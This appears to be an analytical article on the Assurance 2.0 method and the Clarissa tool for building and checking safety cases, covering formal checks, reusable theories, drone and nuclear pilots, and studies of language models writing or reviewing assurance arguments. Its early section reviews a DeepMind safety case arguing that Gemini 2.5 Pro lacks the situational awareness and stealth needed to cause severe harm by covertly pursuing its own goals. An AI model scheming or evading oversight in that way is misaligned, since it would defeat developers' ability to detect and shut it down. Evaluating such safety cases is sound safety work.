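Researchers have since tried Assurance 2.0 on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied it to a fragment of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The claim in this fragment is that the model's developers could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on detecting the attack within a day, updating the safety case within five days and shutting the model down within another day.

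They assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to these three claims, and others to four side-claims. Multiplying all seven gave 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95%, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%. This follows from the formulas, so it would hold with or without Clarissa. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence, but the sum of doubts doesn't, so dropping that assumption wouldn't improve the guarantee.

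They also found a problem with residual risks. The argument relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new kinds of attack. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, the developers should assess the risk under Assurance 2.0, but they can't say much about the risk from attacks they can't foresee. Barrett and colleagues concluded that reliable numbers are hard to get, though trying to produce them can improve the case.

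*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, reviewing a public safety case from Google DeepMind. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. This would require both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, and DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of them.

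The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing side-claims, badly incorporated evidence and unresolved defeaters. They also objected to the argument's disjunctive form. This objection concerns the method's conventions rather than logic, because if severe harm requires two abilities, showing that the model lacks at least one of them validly rules it out.

Two of the reviewers examined every element of the argument and recorded their objections as defeaters. The review's most concrete challenge was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their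 own threshold, which for financial losses was $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that, but the CrowdStrike outage, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, is a good counterexample.

The reviewers also weighed DeepMind's test results with confirmation measures. They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about how the model performed on the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They graded the support in words rather than numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". The team didn't assess overall confidence because too many defeaters were still open.

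It's hard to tell how much the method contributed. The team members noticed many of the problems when they first read the case individually, before the structured analysis, although they had already studied Assurance 2.0. The trial had no comparison group of equally experienced reviewers working without the method, and Bloomfield helped to invent it. The description of the review process doesn't mention Clarissa, so the trial is evidence about experts using Assurance 2.0 rather than about the software.

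## How Clarissa checks the meaning of claims and generates arguments

Clarissa includes tools that interpret the claims, which its structural check doesn't do. Engineers must first restate the claims in a simple formal vocabulary. Murugesan and colleagues demonstrate these tools on ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones.

### From a sentence to a query

The top claim of the ArduCopter case is "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment". In ASCE, an engineer fills in a form for this claim with an object (arducopter_software), a property (fit_for_purpose) and an environment (arducopterEnv).

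This takes some care when a claim mentions several things. "The high-level and low-level requirements are consistent" could mean that neither set contradicts itself or that the two sets agree with each other, so the engineer has to choose which meaning is intended.

ASCE then exports the whole diagram as a logic program. Argument steps become rules and evidence becomes facts. Without its labels, the rule for the top claim is roughly

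fit_for_purpose(arducopter_software) if possesses_overarching_properties(arducopter_software) and explored_as_means_of_compliance(overarching_properties).

The overarching properties are intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, intent means that the developers specified the right behaviour, correctness means that the software does what they specified, and innocuity means that it does nothing else that would be unacceptable. Correctness is the side-claim for this step.

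The user runs the positive query to find out whether the software is fit for purpose. s(CASP) works backwards from the claim, trying to establish the overarching properties, then whatever supports them, and so on down to the evidence. If it succeeds, it displays the chain of reasons as a tree in a web browser. If it fails, the user runs the negative query, and the resulting tree shows why the claim doesn't follow, for example because of an unresolved defeater.

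A successful negative query doesn't mean that the drone is unfit to fly, only that s(CASP) couldn't derive the claim from this case.

The positive query also adds little to the structural check. The exported rule has a third condition, the object-property-environment statement itself, but by default ASCE asserts that statement as a fact. The query then tests only the links the engineer drew in the diagram, which the structural check has already examined. The formal vocabulary matters more for the other checks.

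### When a language model does the translation

Filling in the form for every claim is tedious, so the team added open-source language models to ASCE to extract the entries from the English. Murugesan and colleagues described this support as limited. In *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, Bloomfield (2024) put the accuracy of such translation at about 96% on anonymized claims from real cases.

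*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a later experiment, done with Rushby, that had less favorable results. Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 real claims into subject-verb-object statements and then back into English. The result matched the original directly for 101 claims and kept the meaning for another 148. For the other 36, about 13%, the meaning changed or was lost. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and another claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations".

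If such errors were independent, all ten claims in a run would keep their meaning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but translating claims back into English can miss errors however good the model is. Bloomfield's example is the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb. If the model supplies "is adequate" when it should have supplied "is performed", the translation back will repeat "is adequate" and appear to confirm it.

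That kind of mistake could let a bad case pass. Suppose a rule requires every threat assessment to be adequate. s(CASP) would find that property and report no gap, even though the developers had claimed only that somebody did an assessment.

The opposite mistake, giving one property two names, produces false alarms because s(CASP) compares names rather than meanings. Murugesan and colleagues refer to one property as both "innocuous" and "is_innocuous". A human reader barely notices the difference, but in a logic program these would be two unrelated properties. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal entries with the English before relying on the results, which offsets some of the effort the tools are supposed to save.

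### Six checks and the rules behind them

| Check | What people must supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved defeaters | The defeaters | A recorded doubt blocks "fit for purpose" |
| Correct use of theories | The template and the types of thing that fit its blanks | The properties in the case must match those in the template |
| Consistency | Combinations of properties that conflict | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
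| Adequacy | The properties that a claim requires | Conformance with DO-178C requirements testing needs passed tests, coverage of the requirements and structural coverage of the code |
| Completeness | A list of objects and a property they all need | The security assessment isn't marked complete |
| Compatible theories | Combinations of theories that conflict | Requirements testing for level C used with code coverage for level A |

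Most of these checks depend on rules that people write. s(CASP) treats "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" as unrelated names until somebody writes a rule that they can't both apply to the same object. In 2013 Rushby wanted an automated check that the premises don't contradict each other, and checking claims against such rules partly does this. Suppose one branch of a drone's case contains the claim that the drone lands immediately when the battery runs low, and another contains the claim that it never lands on a road. The two claims conflict if the battery runs low over a motorway, but s(CASP) won't report the conflict unless somebody has anticipated it and written a rule for it.

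The fifth check, "completeness", does less than its name suggests. In the ArduCopter case, the rule is that every assessment must have the property process_complete, and s(CASP) finds that the security assessment lacks it. This is useful to know, but the search covers only the assessments listed in the case, so it can't detect one that was left out. The claim "all hazards have been identified" has long had the same problem. The check also doesn't evaluate how well a completed assessment was done.

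The example of incompatible theories is debatable. Level A is the most demanding level in DO-178C, and measuring code coverage more strictly than a level C system requires isn't contradictory. The combination might still be a sign that somebody copied part of the argument from another project, so it's worth asking about.

Adequacy rules look the most useful, because engineers can write them once and rerun them on every new version of a large case. However, a rule that conformance requires three particular properties is a checklist, and it has the weakness Rushby saw in DO-178C unless somebody also explains why those three are enough.

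Murugesan and colleagues demonstrate the checks but don't show that they find mistakes human reviewers miss. In one example, s(CASP) reports that the ArduCopter software lacks the innocuity property. The authors present this violation as an illustration, not as a flaw they discovered in the case.

### Theories as templates

Many systems rely on static analysis, which examines code without running it, and the argument for trusting the results is much the same each time. In Assurance 2.0, experts can write that argument once as a theory and reuse it. The Clarissa team compares this to defining a function in a program and calling it wherever needed.

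The ArduCopter case uses a static-analysis theory from Varadarajan and colleagues. The theory's top claim is that tool T guarantees, by static analysis of code C of type X for software component S, that the code satisfies property P in environment E. The letters are placeholders to be filled in for each particular case.

A theory also imposes obligations on its users. It can have preconditions. For example, the theory for MC/DC coverage applies only once the requirements-based tests are complete. A theory lists the evidence that each case must supply, and it comes with known defeaters, which the developers must either refute or accept as residual risks.

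For ArduCopter, the team filled in the blanks with the Checker Framework as the tool, ArduCopter as the code and "binary" as the type. This is odd because the Checker Framework analyses Java source code as it compiles. It may be a slip in the paper, but it shows a limit of the check for correct use of theories. A check on types would accept "binary" because it is one of the two types the theory allows.

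The hope is that regulators could approve a theory in advance and then only have to check that it suits each system. This would avoid a lot of repeated argument, but a mistake in an approved theory would affect every case that uses it.

Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, describe the defeaters in a theory as "exhaustively enumerated", but it's hard to see how anyone could know that the list is complete. They also describe building a case from theories as "a seamless, error-free process". This can at most be true of assembling the pieces, because engineers can still choose the wrong theory.

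### Generating a case and updating it

The synthesis assistant automates the assembly. It takes five inputs:

- a top-level claim in a formal language
- a description of the system's structure and artefacts, such as its components, code, requirements and tests
- the theories to use
- possible defeaters
- the available evidence

The assistant applies the theories to the top claim to produce sub-claims and arguments, and adds the relevant evidence and defeaters. In the reactor pilot described below, one theory splits the requirements into functional and non-functional ones, and other theories split these further. The output is one or more candidate cases, each with a diagram and a text summary. The assistant can also point out evidence or components that the argument doesn't use.

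Bloomfield says the assistant can generate every case that meets some constraint and select one by its cost or by how hard it is to understand. Choosing the clearest of several good arguments seems fine, but choosing the cheapest is riskier, since a developer who wants approval could search hundreds of arguments for the one that needs the least evidence. Rushby worried about confirmation bias when people wrote these arguments by hand, and generating them automatically could help a biased developer find a favorable argument faster.

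The team also connected Clarissa to the Evidential Tool Bus, a system that tracks which results depend on which files and reruns the affected tools when a file changes. They call the result continuous assurance. Their demonstration emulates a code change that adds a version of the Java logging library log4j with a known security vulnerability.

When the programmer commits the change, the bus reruns the Checker Framework and then the security analysis that depends on it. The code now violates a property about resource leaks. Other tools store the new evidence, and the synthesis assistant generates a small argument against the claim that relied on the property. The tools merge this argument into the main case as a defeater. *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (Varadarajan, 2024) gives the workflow as a short logic program whose last two steps detect the violated property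 and add the defeater.

Automating this is sensible because the tools flag doubts for people to resolve. A false alarm wastes some time, but it doesn't make the case look stronger than it is. The demonstration works, though, because somebody had already chosen a property that the change would violate and connected it to a claim. It also starts with a change to the code, whereas the most notorious log4j vulnerability had been in the library for years before its disclosure in 2021, so many affected programs hadn't changed at all. To catch such cases, the workflow would also need an up-to-date list of known vulnerabilities.

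### What the trials measured

ArduCopter is the best-documented trial. The case concerns a battery-powered drone that carries out surveillance on its own inside a geofence, a boundary that it mustn't cross. It has three main branches, one for each overarching property:

- The branch on intent argues that the requirements are right, citing compliance with aerospace safety standards and a systematic analysis of security threats.
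- The branch on correctness uses tests, formal verification and reviews.
- The third branch uses formal analyses to argue that the software contains no known hazards or vulnerabilities.

The team defined four theories for the case and recorded defeaters throughout, mostly about weak justifications or missing evidence. They describe the case as realistically sized but don't say how many claims it contains. They also don't report how long s(CASP) took, although they modified it because they were worried about how well it would scale.

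The nuclear pilot used HARDENS, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) research project on a reactor trip system, which shuts a reactor down when something goes wrong. Its engineers used formal verification to make the design correct by construction. According to Bloomfield's abstract for *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, the NRC's longer-term aim was to learn whether such methods could give enough assurance without diverse redundancy, meaning backup systems of a different design.

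Bloomfield reports that ten generic theories, plus some specific additions, could explain the core of the HARDENS case. But the pilot left out the export to Prolog, the confirmation measures and the propagation of confidence. Without the export, s(CASP) has nothing to check, so the pilot provides evidence about theories, defeaters and synthesis, but hardly any about the semantic checks. The pilot was meant to illustrate the method and help the NRC understand it, and Bloomfield says the pilot didn't assess whether the trip system would be acceptable.

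The HARDENS evidence was also unusual because some of it existed only as instructions for generating it, which the pilot team assumed would work. The team had to reconstruct much of the reasoning, and couldn't always tell whether a doubt came from a real gap, the limited scope of HARDENS or their own misunderstanding.

Murugesan and colleagues report that evaluations in avionics and on nuclear reactors "yielded positive feedback from assurance authors and evaluators". They don't say how many people gave feedback or what they compared Clarissa with. They refer readers to the project's final report to DARPA, which they listed in 2024 as due shortly, but it doesn't seem to be public. The published papers and slides contain no measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

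The main engineering benefits therefore remain plausible hypotheses. Clarissa's developers expect fewer errors, and the checks can find some kinds of error, but nobody has reported how many they find in a case that reviewers have already read. Theories should reduce review effort if reviewers don't have to study them from scratch each time, though Bloomfield himself lists "theories hard to understand" among the possible problems. To show reuse, the team would need to use a theory from one system in another, and it is unclear from the accounts of ArduCopter and HARDENS whether the two cases shared any. The log4j demonstration updates a case automatically, but it doesn't show that recertification would be faster, because no regulator recertified anything.

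Somebody also has to write the theories, the consistency rules and the formal entries, and the published accounts don't measure this work. To test Clarissa fairly, researchers could plant errors in a case, give Clarissa to half of the reviewers, and record the errors found and the total hours, including this preparation.

The NRC followed up with a project that builds on Assurance 2.0 and the Clarissa work and aims to make licensing reviews of digital safety systems more efficient and flexible. Clarissa is available from Adelard, now part of NCC Group. On their current project page, Bloomfield and Rushby list the synthesis assistant, translation by language models, and checks for consistency, completeness and "certain forms of well-formedness". The newest application they list is the review of DeepMind's safety case.

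### Language models as authors and reviewers

Other researchers want language models to do more, including writing arguments and finding defeaters. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on such uses and concluded that none had shown these uses to be effective.

Only eight of the 14 described an efficacy study. Some researchers tested a model on the notation for assurance cases, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others asked a model to reproduce small published examples that may have been in its training data. In one test on an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters, but this doesn't show how well it would do on a new system.

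In a test closer to real use, Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for HARDENS, and the models produced similar lists of core risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements. He then estimated the total number of defeaters with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ defeaters and share m of them, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Two lists of 40 that share 23 would suggest a total of about 70, which is close to his estimate from the full lists.

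Bloomfield calls the numbers "not meaningful", and there's reason to think they are too low. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but models with similar training data tend to find the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and makes it look as if fewer remain. The models also missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered key, although they found its general class. He still valued the second opinion, but found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace actual thinking.

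In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had four language models review whole assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and put these in the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others and sometimes gave advice too generic to be useful. Those models are now well behind the best, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

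Experts also disagree about what counts as a good defeater, so better models won't settle the question. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of defeaters that a model had written for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. The experts rated each defeater's account of what was wrong, where, and why. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), never exceeded 0.442. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters it was −0.024, slightly worse than chance.

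That last figure sounds worse than it is, though the experts' agreement is still hardly reassuring. They gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, but both gave the top score so often that chance alone would produce 57% agreement. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the grading. Its average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.84, but they trained it on defeaters that the experts agreed about, so its grades don't show which expert was right about the others.

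*Understanding* (2026) addresses a different worry, that automation makes it easier to produce documents nobody understands. It proposes judging automation by whether it improves or degrades the understanding of the people who rely on the case. Graydon and Lehman make the related point that overseeing a model by checking its output is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do the checking.

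They also ask what baseline the language models should be compared with. Researchers usually compare them with people working unaided, but they could also compare them with people who have a checklist of common defeaters. Clarissa already keeps libraries of defeaters, so it could supply that checklist without using a language model.
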